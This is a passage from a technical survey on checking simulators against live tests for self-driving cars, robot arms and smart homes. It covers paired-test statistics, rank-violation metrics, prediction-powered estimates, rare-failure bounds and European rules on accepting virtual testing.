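A drawback of these limits is that they tend to be looser when there are fewer track runs, because a small sample requires a wider margin. The limit for the gap between paths was 2.4 metres in the motorway scenario, which had five track runs, and 6.7 metres in the pedestrian scenario, which had three. Reisgys and colleagues don't regard comparing one simulated run with one track run as validation, because they think validation requires repeated runs of both.

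*Empirical Simulation Validation* (Hungar, Temme and colleagues, 2023), from the German research project VVM, compares proving-ground and simulated runs of the same automated driving software in seven scenarios. The simulator moved the other vehicle along its recorded path. In one scenario, the car had to decide whether to turn left ahead of an oncoming vehicle. It did so in both runs, and its speeds differed by less than 1 m/s, a limit the paper describes as illustrative. The sensor data matched less well. In particular, the simulated lidar produced too few ghost objects (detections of things that aren't there).

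The ghost objects made no difference to this decision because the gap in traffic was large. If the gap had been close to the smallest the software accepts, a ghost object might have made the real car wait while the simulated one turned. Paired tests of easy decisions are therefore weak evidence about difficult ones.

### Swapping one layer at a time

When the two runs differ, engineers can look for the faulty layer by replacing simulated parts with real ones. Suppose a simulated car stops 5 metres before an obstacle and the real car stops only 1 metre before it. Engineers feed real sensor signals into the simulator, connect real brakes to it, or do both:

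| Sensor signals | Brakes | Final gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | 5 m |
| Real | Simulated | 3 m |
| Simulated | Real | 4 m |
| Real | Real | 1 m |

The real sensor signals alone reduce the gap by 2 metres and the real brakes alone by 1 metre. The remaining 1 metre of the difference appears only when both parts are real. This may be because the real sensor detects the obstacle late, so the car has to brake hard, and the brake model is least accurate under hard braking. Testing every combination reveals such interactions, but the number of combinations doubles with each layer. Ten layers have 1,024 combinations, so engineers have to limit themselves to swapping single layers and a few pairs they suspect of interacting.

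Recorded signals are the easiest real part to insert, but they stay valid only until the simulated car departs from the recorded path. Zhang describes a comparison that avoids this problem. Engineers give the same sensor data to the physical and virtual versions of the driving system and compare the outputs of perception, planning and control. They then look for the cause of any mismatch at the first stage where the outputs differ.

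Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, took a similar approach to robot arms. To isolate the arm's movement, they sent recorded commands to a simulated arm and measured how far its hand deviated from the recorded positions and angles. They then adjusted the simulated joints' stiffness and damping to reduce the difference. For the camera images, they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, so that a large part of the image was no longer simulated.

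### The same ranking

That work produced SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for comparing robot policies. These policies turn camera images and an instruction, such as to put a banana in a box, into arm movements. Li and colleagues want a policy that beats another on the real robot to beat it in simulation too, so that developers can tell whether a change was an improvement. They do not try to reproduce each real run or replace real tests.

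They consider Pearson's correlation insufficient for this. It penalises a simulator that gets the order right but not along a straight line, and when all the policies perform about equally well, random variation in the real tests can change it drastically. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order, treats a swap of two near-equal policies like a swap of a good one and a bad one. Li and colleagues therefore propose the mean maximum rank violation. For *N* policies with real success rates *R*<sub>*i*</sub>, it is

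MMRV = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> ( |*R*<sub>*i*</sub> − *R*<sub>*j*</sub>| if the simulator puts *i* and *j* in the wrong order, otherwise 0 ).

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 50% and 48% of real attempts. If the simulator swaps the last two, the result is (0 + 0.02 + 0.02) / 3, or about 0.013. If it swaps the first two, the result is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0) / 3 = 0.2. Spearman's correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although only the second mistake would lead the developer to choose a much worse policy.

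Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between results in SIMPLER and in reality, in about 1,500 runs with two types of robot. But *AutoEval* (2025) later found that, for one of those types, SIMPLER agreed less well with tests people ran on the real robot than an automated test on the real robot did.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators, with 1,115 attempts on real robots for comparison. The tests varied the lighting and image quality, the positions of objects, the wording of the instructions, or the objects themselves. The table gives Spearman's correlation between each simulator's ranking and the real one:

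| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Language | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the instructions changed, but no better than chance when the images changed. A simulator's ability to rank systems therefore depends on the kind of scenario, and an average over several kinds can overstate that ability for some and understate it for others.

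Some of the disagreement may come from chance in the real tests. Each policy made about 45 real attempts per kind of change, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, enough to swap the ranking of two similar policies. Chance is a less convincing explanation for VLA-Arena's result on vision, where the mean maximum rank violation was 0.188, meaning that it reversed policies whose real success rates differed by almost 19 points on average. The study also used a different robot from Li and colleagues', so its low figures for SIMPLER don't refute theirs, but they show that a correlation found on one robot may not hold on another.

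The same paper examines whether policies fail for the same reasons in simulation as in reality. On the real robots, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changed positions. The pattern was the same in REALM, but in VLA-Arena changed positions were the main problem, so a developer relying on VLA-Arena might have worked on the wrong weakness. Training the policies briefly on data from REALM raised REALM's average correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, but this changes the policies being tested, not the simulator.

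Several groups now replace the physics simulator with a world model. Another model or a person then watches the generated video and decides whether the robot succeeded. The reported correlations are very high in *RoboWorld* (2026), *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), *PrimeSim* (2026) and *BWM* (2026), but the tests behind them differ:

| Source | Compared with | Policies | Policy reacts to generated video? | Pearson's *r* |
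|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | Real robots | 8 | Yes | 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robots | 6 | No | 0.983 |
| *PrimeSim* | LIBERO simulator | 8 | Yes | 0.99 |
| *BWM* | RoboTwin simulator | 5 | Yes | 0.978 |

Half of these comparisons involve no real robot. They show that a learned simulator can imitate a conventional one, but not that the conventional one matches reality. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model received a fixed sequence of actions, so the policy never responded to the generated images. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) includes a similar test and notes that it measures how well the model predicts the outcomes of given movements, not how a policy behaves in a closed loop.

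High correlations are also easier to achieve if the policies differ greatly. Suppose a simulator's success rates are off by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected correlation is 20 / √(20² + 5²), or 0.97. If they have a standard deviation of 5 points, it drops to 0.71 with the same simulator. In *PrimeSim*, the policies' success rates ranged from 29% to 85%, which makes them much easier to compare than two nearly finished versions that a developer has to choose between.

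Not every world model does well. *BWM* lists six, with correlations from 0.483 to 0.986 on the same five policies. In *PrimeSim*, an older model had a correlation of 0.91 but ranked several policies in the wrong order. It also underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, and the best policies are usually the candidates for release.

Other world models overestimate how often policies succeed. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that an existing one showed completed tasks after the gripper had failed to grasp the object. The fitted line for this model was 0.919 × the reference success rate + 0.087, so it would give a policy that never succeeds a success rate of almost 9%. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that tasks were easier in both world models it tested than in reality, though with only five real attempts per policy and task. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy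 Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports a slight bias in the same direction on most of its tasks and argues that large differences between policies still carry over to reality. That argument reasonably justifies using the simulator to choose a policy, but not to predict how often the policy will fail.

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that agreement between the simulator and real runs depends on the policies tested. A simulator that ranks familiar policies correctly may incorrectly rank a new one that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the generated video. A policy that exploits a flaw could rank first as a result.

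### The same verdict on a test track

A simulator can rank cars correctly and still pass the chosen car in a scenario where it would hit a pedestrian in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simulator's verdicts on individual scenarios with a car running Apollo, an open-source driving system. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated in the road and walked on. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

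The car was unsafe in 2% of 1,294 simulated tests. From these tests, the team picked two failures, two safe cases and three "marginal" cases, which had passed but lay close to failures in their settings. They repeated all seven on a test track with a pedestrian dummy, for a total of 23 runs:

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 3 | 5 |
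| Safe | 15 | 14 | 1 |

The real runs matched 62.5% of the simulated failures and 93.3% of the simulated passes. One of the unsafe runs ended in a collision with the dummy. The only false clearance, a case that passed in simulation but was unsafe in the real run, was marginal. The car came within 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. That simulated distance was the second largest among the five passing cases, so a wide margin in simulation did not rule out an unsafe real run. The nearby failures were a better warning, although one false clearance is weak evidence for either point.

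The false clearance rate of 1 in 15 is uncertain. Even if the 15 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend to 32%, and the runs came from only five test cases. A low rate can still mean many missed failures when most tests pass. About 26 of the simulated tests failed and 1,268 passed. If the track results applied to all of them, roughly 16 of the simulated failures and 85 of the passes would be real failures. These numbers are only an illustration, because the team deliberately chose some passes close to failures. To correct a simulated failure rate, a developer needs pairs chosen at random or with known probabilities.

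Repeated track runs of the same test also differed considerably. In one case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. One reason was that a person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To remove this source of error, the team took the actual timing from the recordings of four runs and simulated each run five more times. On a measure that counts a metre and a second as equal, the simulated car still differed from the real one by 5 to 11 at the worst moment, while the five simulations differed from each other by only 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly reproduce a slight uphill slope.

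Fremont and colleagues traced the six unsafe track runs to the driving software. In four runs, the software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run with the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The team analyzed causes only for the track runs, so a simulated failure and its real counterpart may have had different causes. In that case, fixing the simulated failure would not have fixed the real one.

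The experiment also shows how much labor paired tests take, which is why they are scarce. About eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day to do around 25 runs.

### Lights that were still on

Smart homes are cheaper to test than cars, and a failure rarely hurts anyone. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, asked how often a pass in a simulated home holds in a real one. Their framework defines two measures for a given property, such as "the light is off". With *V*<sub>sim</sub> and *V*<sub>real</sub> as the verdicts in simulation and in reality, verdict fidelity is

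VF = P(*V*<sub>sim</sub> = *V*<sub>real</sub>),

and false clearance risk is

FCR = P(*V*<sub>real</sub> = fail | *V*<sub>sim</sub> = pass).

In the track test by Fremont and colleagues, verdict fidelity would be 19 / 23, or 83%, and false clearance risk would be 1 / 15, or 7%. False clearance risk matters more when deciding whether to release the system, because false alarms lower fidelity without endangering anyone.

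Both measures exclude cases without a clear verdict, such as those with a missing record. The framework reports the number of excluded cases because testers could otherwise achieve almost perfect agreement by leaving out everything that is hard to observe.

The real verdict on a light comes from a camera, which first has to show that it can distinguish on from off. Zhan and colleagues film the light in both states and take the median brightness, *L*, of five frames of each. The camera qualifies if

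|*L*<sub>on</sub> − *L*<sub>off</sub>| ≥ max(10, 20 × MAD),

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much the brightness varies between frames of the same state. This requirement ruled out some sessions in which midday sun or dusk made the two states too similar.

The main simulator, SimuHome, passed all 240 trials in which a fixed program of commands switched lights on or off. The results in the real home depended on what the team checked, and when:

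| Check | Failures in the real home |
|---|---|
| Was the new state in place when the command reported completion? | 240 of 240 |
| Did the software report the right state shortly afterwards? | 20 of 240 |
| Did the camera see the right state shortly afterwards? | 42 of 240 |
| Was the state right once everything had settled? | 0 of 240 |

The 42 failures the camera detected were lights that were still on a fraction of a second after the command to switch them off. A simulator in which lights change instantly doesn't reproduce this delay. A benchmark that checks only the final state would miss these failures, which is fine for most lights. The delay matters if an agent checks a device immediately and bases its next action on the result, particularly if the device is a heater.

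Zhan and colleagues then let AI agents choose the commands. With one agent, which plans its steps in advance, all 32 physical trials matched their simulated counterparts, and the camera captured 12 brief failures. Another agent took the intended action in only 23 of 32 trials. In the other nine it did something else or nothing, so there was no pair to compare. The same agent program took the planned actions in every simulated trial when it used a different language model and provider. Paired tests of agents can therefore fail before they measure the simulator's accuracy.

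The team also repeated the lamp-switching test in an office and a second home with other devices. The checks at completion, the checks of the reported state and the checks of the settled state found no false clearances at either site. The software at both sites reports a new state only after the device has confirmed it. The cameras could not time changes of less than a second, so these tests can't show whether there were brief visible failures. But they do show that a false clearance rate measured in one home can't simply be applied to another.

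### Predicting which passes will fail

A developer would rather know in advance which simulated passes to distrust. From nine sessions with 1,070 simulated passes, Zhan and colleagues compiled a risk profile. It groups the passes by the property checked, the stage or direction of the action (such as switching off) and the route from command to device. If *k* of the *n* passes in a group failed in reality, the estimated risk is

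(*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1).

The added half keeps the estimated risk above zero for a group with no failures. With no failures in 30 passes, for example, the estimate is 1.6%. Zhan and colleagues froze the profile before the next tests and recorded a digital fingerprint of it, so that nobody could adjust it later.

They tested the profile on an arrangement in which opening a door switches on a lamp, having left the physical version of it out of the calibration. The passes under test came from the home's real control software connected to virtual devices, not from SimuHome, so the final test covers the step from virtual to physical devices but not the step from the simulator to real software.

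They scored each forecast by the square of its difference from the outcome, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. There were three sessions in natural light and later eight more in which curtains controlled the light:

| Forecast | First 3 sessions | Later 8 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Rates by route only | 0.162 | 0.200 |
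| Lookup table of delays for each device | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The profile beat the forecast by route in all eleven sessions, but that forecast is easy to beat because it groups checks that always fail with checks that never do. The lookup table did much better than the profile in the later sessions, beating it in seven of the eight. If conditions stay the same, a developer may do best to measure each device and record how long it takes. Zhan and colleagues hypothesize that their profile might cope better with changing conditions.

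The eleven sessions also provide less evidence than eleven independent sessions would, because the eight later ones took place on a single day and six of those eight produced the same outcomes in all twelve trials.

### Why a second simulator may add nothing

If paired tests are too expensive, a developer might run a second simulator and trust only the cases that pass in both. The benefit depends on whether the two simulators make different mistakes. Suppose 20% of cases would fail in reality, and each simulator misses half of these but never fails a good case. A case that passes one simulator then has an 11% chance of failing in reality (0.1 / 0.9). If the second simulator's mistakes are independent of the first's, passing both lowers that chance to 6% (0.05 / 0.85). If both miss the same failures, it stays at 11%.

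Zhan and colleagues tried this with a second smart-home simulator, S5-HES, on 160 of the stored light trials. SimuHome had passed all 160, but the camera had recorded failures in 30 of them (18.75%). S5-HES advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not evaluate the 40 trials with a check after 0.05 seconds. It passed the other 120, including 21 (17.5%) in which the camera had recorded failures. S5-HES therefore detected none of the failures, and the failure rate among passed trials fell slightly only because the 40 trials it could not evaluate were excluded.

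S5-HES appeared flawless when judged by the software's reported state, with no false clearances in 120 trials. SimuHome had 20 in 160, all in the trials with the earliest check, which were too fast for its clock.

Developers of different simulators often simplify the same things, because the same details are tedious to model or seem unimportant. A second simulator is more useful if its developers simplified different things. For the lights, the second simulator could be a crude model that leaves out the rooms and furniture but includes each lamp's measured delay.

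## Combining a few live tests with many simulated ones

An inaccurate simulator can still reduce the number of live tests needed if developers know how far off it is on average. Suppose an agent's pass rate is 12 percentage points higher with simulated customers than with real ones. Developers can then run thousands of simulations and subtract 12 points from the pass rate. They can estimate this correction from paired tests, which run the same cases live and in simulation. This approach requires live runs of the complete system, unlike the worst-case bounds that Reeb and colleagues calculate from component recordings, but a few dozen runs may be enough.

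### Correcting the simulated average

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In astronomy, for example, people label a few galaxies as spiral or not, and a vision program labels the rest. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the method to robots and called the result SureSim. Each run gets a score between 0 (failure) and 1 (success). With *Y* as the real score, *f* as the simulated score, *n* pairs and *N* further simulated runs, the estimate of the real success rate is

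(1/*N*) Σ *f*<sub>*j*</sub> + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *f*<sub>*i*</sub>).

The first sum covers the further simulated runs and the second covers the pairs. SureSim's main version also includes the paired simulated runs in the first average, which makes little difference when *N* is much larger than *n*.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the developer repeated the whole experiment many times. The first term averages to the simulator's success rate, and the second averages to the real success rate minus the simulator's. Adding them cancels the simulator's rate, however wrong it is, and leaves the real success rate.

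This works only if the pairs and the further simulated runs are both drawn from the conditions of use. SureSim therefore draws all *n* + *N* scenarios at random from those conditions, then picks *n* of them at random for live tests. Suppose a driving simulator overstates the pass rate by 5 points in daylight and 25 points at night, and half of all trips are at night. A team that runs its live tests only in daylight will subtract 5 points instead of the correct 15, and so overestimate the real pass rate by 10 points. More simulated runs would make the estimate look more precise without reducing this error.

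The correction also applies only to the version of the system tested in the pairs. If a developer changes the agent, the old pairs no longer show how far off the simulator is. For a customer-service agent, the developer could get new live results from an A/B test, which randomly assigns real users to one of two versions, but would still have to recreate each request in simulation to form a pair.

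Random selection can waste live trials on uninformative cases. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead uses a statistical model to choose which camera viewpoints, table heights and object positions to test next, using at most 100 real trials. Live tests chosen this way over-represent some conditions, so the formula above can't give them equal weights.

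### Same pass rates, different value

Two simulators can produce the same estimate and differ greatly in how many live tests they save. Here a developer has run 50 paired tests with each:

| Result of the pair | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass in both | 35 | 29 |
| Pass only in simulation | 6 | 12 |
| Pass only for real | 0 | 6 |
| Fail in both | 9 | 3 |

Of the 50 real runs, 35 passed (70%). With either simulator, 41 of the 50 simulated runs passed (82%), as did 80% of another 950 simulated runs. Both simulators therefore give an estimate of 80 + (70 − 82) = 68%.

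To find its precision, one calculates how much the difference *Y* − *f* varies between pairs. It is 0 if the verdicts agree, −1 if only the simulated run passes and +1 if only the real one does. For simulator A, the mean is −0.12 and the variance is 6/50 − 0.12² = 0.1056. The variance of the estimate also includes a small contribution from the 950 further runs:

0.1056 / 50 + (0.8 × 0.2) / 950 = 0.00228.

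A single live test has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so matching this precision with live tests alone would take 0.21 / 0.00228, or about 92 runs, almost twice the 50 used here. Even an unlimited number of simulated runs would only raise the equivalent number of live tests from 92 to 99, because the uncertainty in the correction would remain.

With simulator B, the verdicts differ in 18 of the 50 pairs instead of 6. The variance of the differences is 18/50 − 0.12² = 0.3456, and the variance of the estimate is 0.00708. The estimate is only about as precise as one from 30 live tests, so the developer would have done better to use the 50 live results alone.

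Simulator B's verdicts match the real ones in 64% of the pairs, but two unrelated sets of verdicts with these pass rates would match in 63%. Simulator B estimates the average about as accurately as simulator A, but it is almost useless for predicting which scenarios will fail. A simulator reduces the number of live tests needed only if its results correlate with the real results across scenarios.

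Badithela and colleagues recommend checking, before committing to large-scale simulation, that the differences between live and simulated scores have a smaller variance than the live scores. If live and simulated scores have equal variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

### Giving the simulator less weight

A developer can avoid simulator B's loss by relying on it less. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use an older statistical technique called control variates for this. The estimate becomes

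mean *Y* − *β* × (mean *f* in the pairs − mean *f* in the further runs).

In the example, the paired scenarios were slightly easier than usual in simulation, with a pass rate of 82% against 80%. If real results follow simulated ones, those scenarios were probably easier in reality too, so the live average of 70% should be adjusted down a little. The weight *β* sets the size of the adjustment. At 0 the estimate is just the live average, and at 1 it is the prediction-powered estimate above.

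The best weight is *N* / (*N* + *n*) times the covariance of *Y* and *f*, divided by the variance of *f*. With that weight, and *ρ* as the correlation between real and simulated scores, the variance of the estimate is

(1/*n*) × (1 − *ρ*² × *N* / (*N* + *n*)) × Var(*Y*).

Simulator A has a correlation of 0.72, which gives it a weight of 0.81 and makes the estimate as precise as one from 97 live tests. Simulator B has a correlation of 0.03, so its weight is only 0.04 and the estimate is about as precise as one from the 50 live tests alone.

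With unlimited simulated runs, the variance falls to 1 − *ρ*² of its live-only value. This limits what any simulator can contribute:

| Correlation | Remaining variance | Live tests that 50 pairs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 55 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 98 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 263 |

In practice, a developer has to estimate the weight and the variance from the same few pairs, and the estimated variance can be too low. Badithela and colleagues tested this with two versions of a simulator, using one in place of reality, and found that the intervals from control variates could become less reliable as the number of simulated runs grew.

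SureSim's intervals are valid at their stated confidence level for any number of pairs. For each candidate success rate, the calculation tracks an imaginary gambler who bets on the results at odds that would be fair if that rate were correct. At fair odds, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten. The calculation rules out any candidate for which the gambler does so, and the remaining candidates form the 90% interval.

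### Robot arms and unfamiliar objects

Badithela and colleagues tried SureSim on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and placed it in a simulated copy of the workspace. One policy was trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested on the same task with other objects. Another, a general-purpose policy called π0, was trained to put seven objects into a box and tested with the rest. Runs earned partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp.

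One simulated run predicts one live run poorly because chance affects each differently. The team therefore started both with the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They also averaged 20 simulated runs for each starting position, shifting the object slightly within a two-centimetre square. This made the simulated scores steadier without additional live trials.

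Each experiment used 60 pairs, with up to 700 further simulated objects for the tomato policy and about 2,100 further simulated runs for π0:

| | Tomato policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three easy positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the pairs | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
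| Live trials saved | Over 25% | Over 20% | None |

For the tomato policy, SureSim reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching the same width with live trials alone would have taken about 82 runs instead of 60. Based on the variances, the 60 pairs should have been as informative as more than 100 live trials, so some of the benefit was probably lost in guaranteeing that the interval holds for small samples.

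The simulator didn't help with the three easy positions because π0 almost always succeeded there, which left few real failures to predict. Adding a harder fourth position raised the correlation to 0.59 with the same robot, policy and simulator. The simulator could distinguish hard positions from easy ones but couldn't predict the occasional failure in an easy one. This method may therefore help least with systems close to release, which rarely fail.

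The experiments also depart from the method's main assumption. Nobody has a collection of thousands of real objects with matching 3D models, so the additional simulated objects came from a public library. Badithela and colleagues removed those whose type or shape had no counterpart among the real objects, but some difference remained. In the test with four positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the others. The formula gives 0.825 − 0.820 + 0.772 = 0.777, almost 0.05 below the average real score. If the 120 real objects represent the conditions of use, this estimate is too low, and the interval's guarantee doesn't cover the error.

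### Recorded drives and a four-legged robot

Luo and colleagues report much larger savings on recorded drives. They paired 138 real drives through intersections with reconstructions in an NVIDIA simulator, using the same driving software in both, and added 781 simulated runs. For the distance to the nearest other vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995. The variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%, making it as precise as an estimate from 807 live samples alone. On curved roads, with 75 pairs and 423 further simulated runs, the variance fell by 69.5%. Even a perfect simulator could have reduced the variance at the intersections by only 781 / (781 + 138), or 85%, so the number of simulated runs was the main limit.

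The set-up probably explains part of the high correlation. A simulator that reconstructs a recorded drive and runs the same software through it should come close to the recorded distances. New software would have no pairs until someone had driven it on the road, and the correlation might be much lower.

A four-legged robot was a harder test. Luo and colleagues measured how closely it followed commands to walk or turn at a given speed, using 200 pairs and 400 further simulated runs. The correlation between simulated and real error was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by only 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a program that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer be used for the estimate, so its variance was only about 6% lower than with live tests alone.

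According to the paper, achieving the same improvement without simulation would have taken 38% more live tests. But variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a 6% reduction corresponds to only about 6% more tests. The higher figure appears to leave out the training pairs. It would apply if the program could learn from other data. Luo and colleagues found this possible in another experiment, where a similar program still raised the correlation after training only on other types of driving scene.

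In that experiment, both kinds of test were simulations. Luo and colleagues used open-loop runs, which take less computing, to estimate the results of closed-loop ones. In scenes with a long vehicle nearby, 350 pairs of open-loop and closed-loop runs plus 1,669 further open-loop runs were as informative about one measure of path error as 715 closed-loop runs. Open-loop replay can therefore reduce the computing needed even where it is too inaccurate to replace closed-loop simulation.

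### Three sets of twenty pairs

If developers choose their own test cases, two laboratories may get different results for the same robot policy. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Beyond Binary Success* with MetaFine, a platform for testing precise robot movements. The platform defines the range of conditions, draws the scenarios at random and designates some for live tests. The laboratory scans its workspace with a phone to create a simulated copy. It then runs every scenario in simulation and also runs the designated ones on its robot. MetaFine uses the same prediction-powered formula to combine the results.

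Xu and colleagues had a robot arm grasp a block shaped like the letter E. They tested π0 and a related policy, π0.5, with three sets of 20 pairs and 1,000 further simulated runs each. Another 300 live runs of each policy provided a reference. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Live runs only | Combined estimate | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75, 55, 75 | 70, 66, 71 | 65.0 |
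| π0 | 65, 65, 55 | 57, 57, 62 | 60.3 |

The standard deviation between sets fell from 11.5 to 2.6 points for π0.5 and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method makes small live tests much more stable.

The paper's own pairs suggest that adding simulated runs makes the estimate less precise than using live runs alone. For π0.5, 29 of the 60 pairs passed in both settings, 12 passed only in the live run, 7 passed only in simulation, and 12 failed in both. The correlation is 0.32, and the differences between live and simulated results vary more than the live results do. A combined estimate from 20 pairs should therefore have a standard deviation of about 12.5 percentage points, compared with 10.4 for 20 live runs alone. For π0, where the correlation is 0.48, the expected standard deviations are 11.3 points for the combined estimate and 10.9 for live runs alone.

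The small spread in the table is therefore probably due to chance. Three sets are too few to measure a spread, but the pair counts use all 60 pairs. A control-variate weight would have helped a little, making 20 pairs equivalent to about 22 live runs for π0.5 and 26 for π0.

### Failures too rare to appear in the pairs

All these experiments estimate an average. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not capture safety-critical concerns, and they leave rare, extreme outcomes to future work.

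If a system fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or roughly *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below some limit, a tester needs enough failure-free runs to push this chance down to 5% at the limit:

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*.

For a limit of one in a million, the tester needs about three million live runs without a failure. Betschinske and colleagues give the same formula for kilometres of road testing. If the plan allows one failure, the number rises to about 4.7 million. The tester has to choose the plan in advance, because extending a three-million-run test after a failure gives an unsafe system a second chance to pass.

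Fifty live runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, and adding simulated runs doesn't remove this limit. If all 50 pairs pass both live and in simulation, and a million further simulated runs also pass, then the correction and the variance of the differences are both zero. The estimated failure rate is then zero, and the usual variance formula gives no uncertainty. But up to 6% of the simulated passes could still be false clearances. To show from pairs alone that false clearances are rarer than one in a million, the developer would need three million pairs, each with a live run.

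Developers who want a tighter limit need information about where failures can occur. Suppose a car is allowed to hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van at most once in a million kilometres, and such encounters happen once in 10,000 kilometres. The car may then fail in at most one of 100 encounters. About 300 encounters without a failure show this with 95% confidence, and testers can stage them on a test track instead of driving three million kilometres to meet them. If the frequency of encounters is also an estimate, the frequency and the failure rate each need a limit with 97.5% confidence to give 95% overall, which raises the number of staged encounters to about 370. The result applies only to this type of failure, and holds only if the staged encounters resemble those on the road.

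### Defensible ways to reduce field testing

Betschinske and colleagues discuss this kind of decomposition as one of ten ways to reduce field testing for driver-assistance and automated driving systems. They consider it mathematically well defined, but its validity depends on whether the probabilities stay the same when the system changes.

A related approach, among the readiest for use, takes into account that a dangerous action doesn't always cause harm. If one in 100 needless emergency brakings leads to a rear-end collision, the limit for needless braking can be 100 times the limit for such collisions, and the required test distance is one-hundredth as long. The argument fails if the system's needless braking happens mainly in dense traffic, where more than one in 100 brakings leads to a collision.

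Sequential testing, which evaluates data as they arrive, is also ready for use. If testers set suitable limits in advance, they can continue after a failure without weakening the confidence level. But sequential testing rarely shortens a test in which no failures occur. At 99% confidence, it could do so only if the test had at least about a 92% chance of rejecting a system that meets the stricter target.

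Extreme value analysis extrapolates from near misses to collisions, for example by fitting a curve to the smallest distances between vehicles. In the studies that Betschinske and colleagues reviewed, it needed far less driving than waiting for collisions would. Its estimates depend heavily on the choice of measure and on whether near misses and collisions follow the same curve. Accepting a lower confidence level is the easiest way to reduce the required driving, but Betschinske and colleagues warn that doing so without a good reason may amount to negligence.

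They also consider it reasonable to replay old drives instead of repeating the field test if only the software has changed and engineers have validated the replay. A sensor with a different resolution or mounting position would record different data, so the complete system would need another full field test. Old recordings also become less relevant as traffic changes, even if the car's hardware stays the same.

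## What regulators and test authorities accept in place of live tests

Whether a developer can skip a live test also depends on who must accept the result. In Europe and Japan, a manufacturer needs approval from a public authority before it can sell a new type of vehicle. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards.

European authorities already accepted simulation for ordinary vehicle parts. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the manufacturer supplies a mathematical model of the vehicle or part, and a physical test must confirm the model's results. For a bracket that must hold a certain load, one such test may be enough. An automated car chooses its own actions, so a match between simulation and test in one scenario is weaker evidence that they will match in another.

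### Rules for single functions

Several regulations of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which many countries outside Europe also apply, cover one driving function each. According to *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026), three of them now allow virtual tests as evidence for approval, provided that the manufacturer validates the results against physical tests at the same facility: No. 152 (emergency braking), No. 157 (automated lane keeping) and No. 171 (systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises). For No. 171, UNECE has one annex on physical tests and another on the simulator's credibility. Volvo's comparison of simulated and real manoeuvres was made for this kind of rule.

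Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety but cannot ban them, is more lenient about the perception layer. Its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* allows simulations that assume perfect perception. The virtual sensors need the same position, field of view and range as the real ones, but they may report everything in view correctly. The vehicle-dynamics model can also be simplified if it keeps the characteristics that matter in the test.

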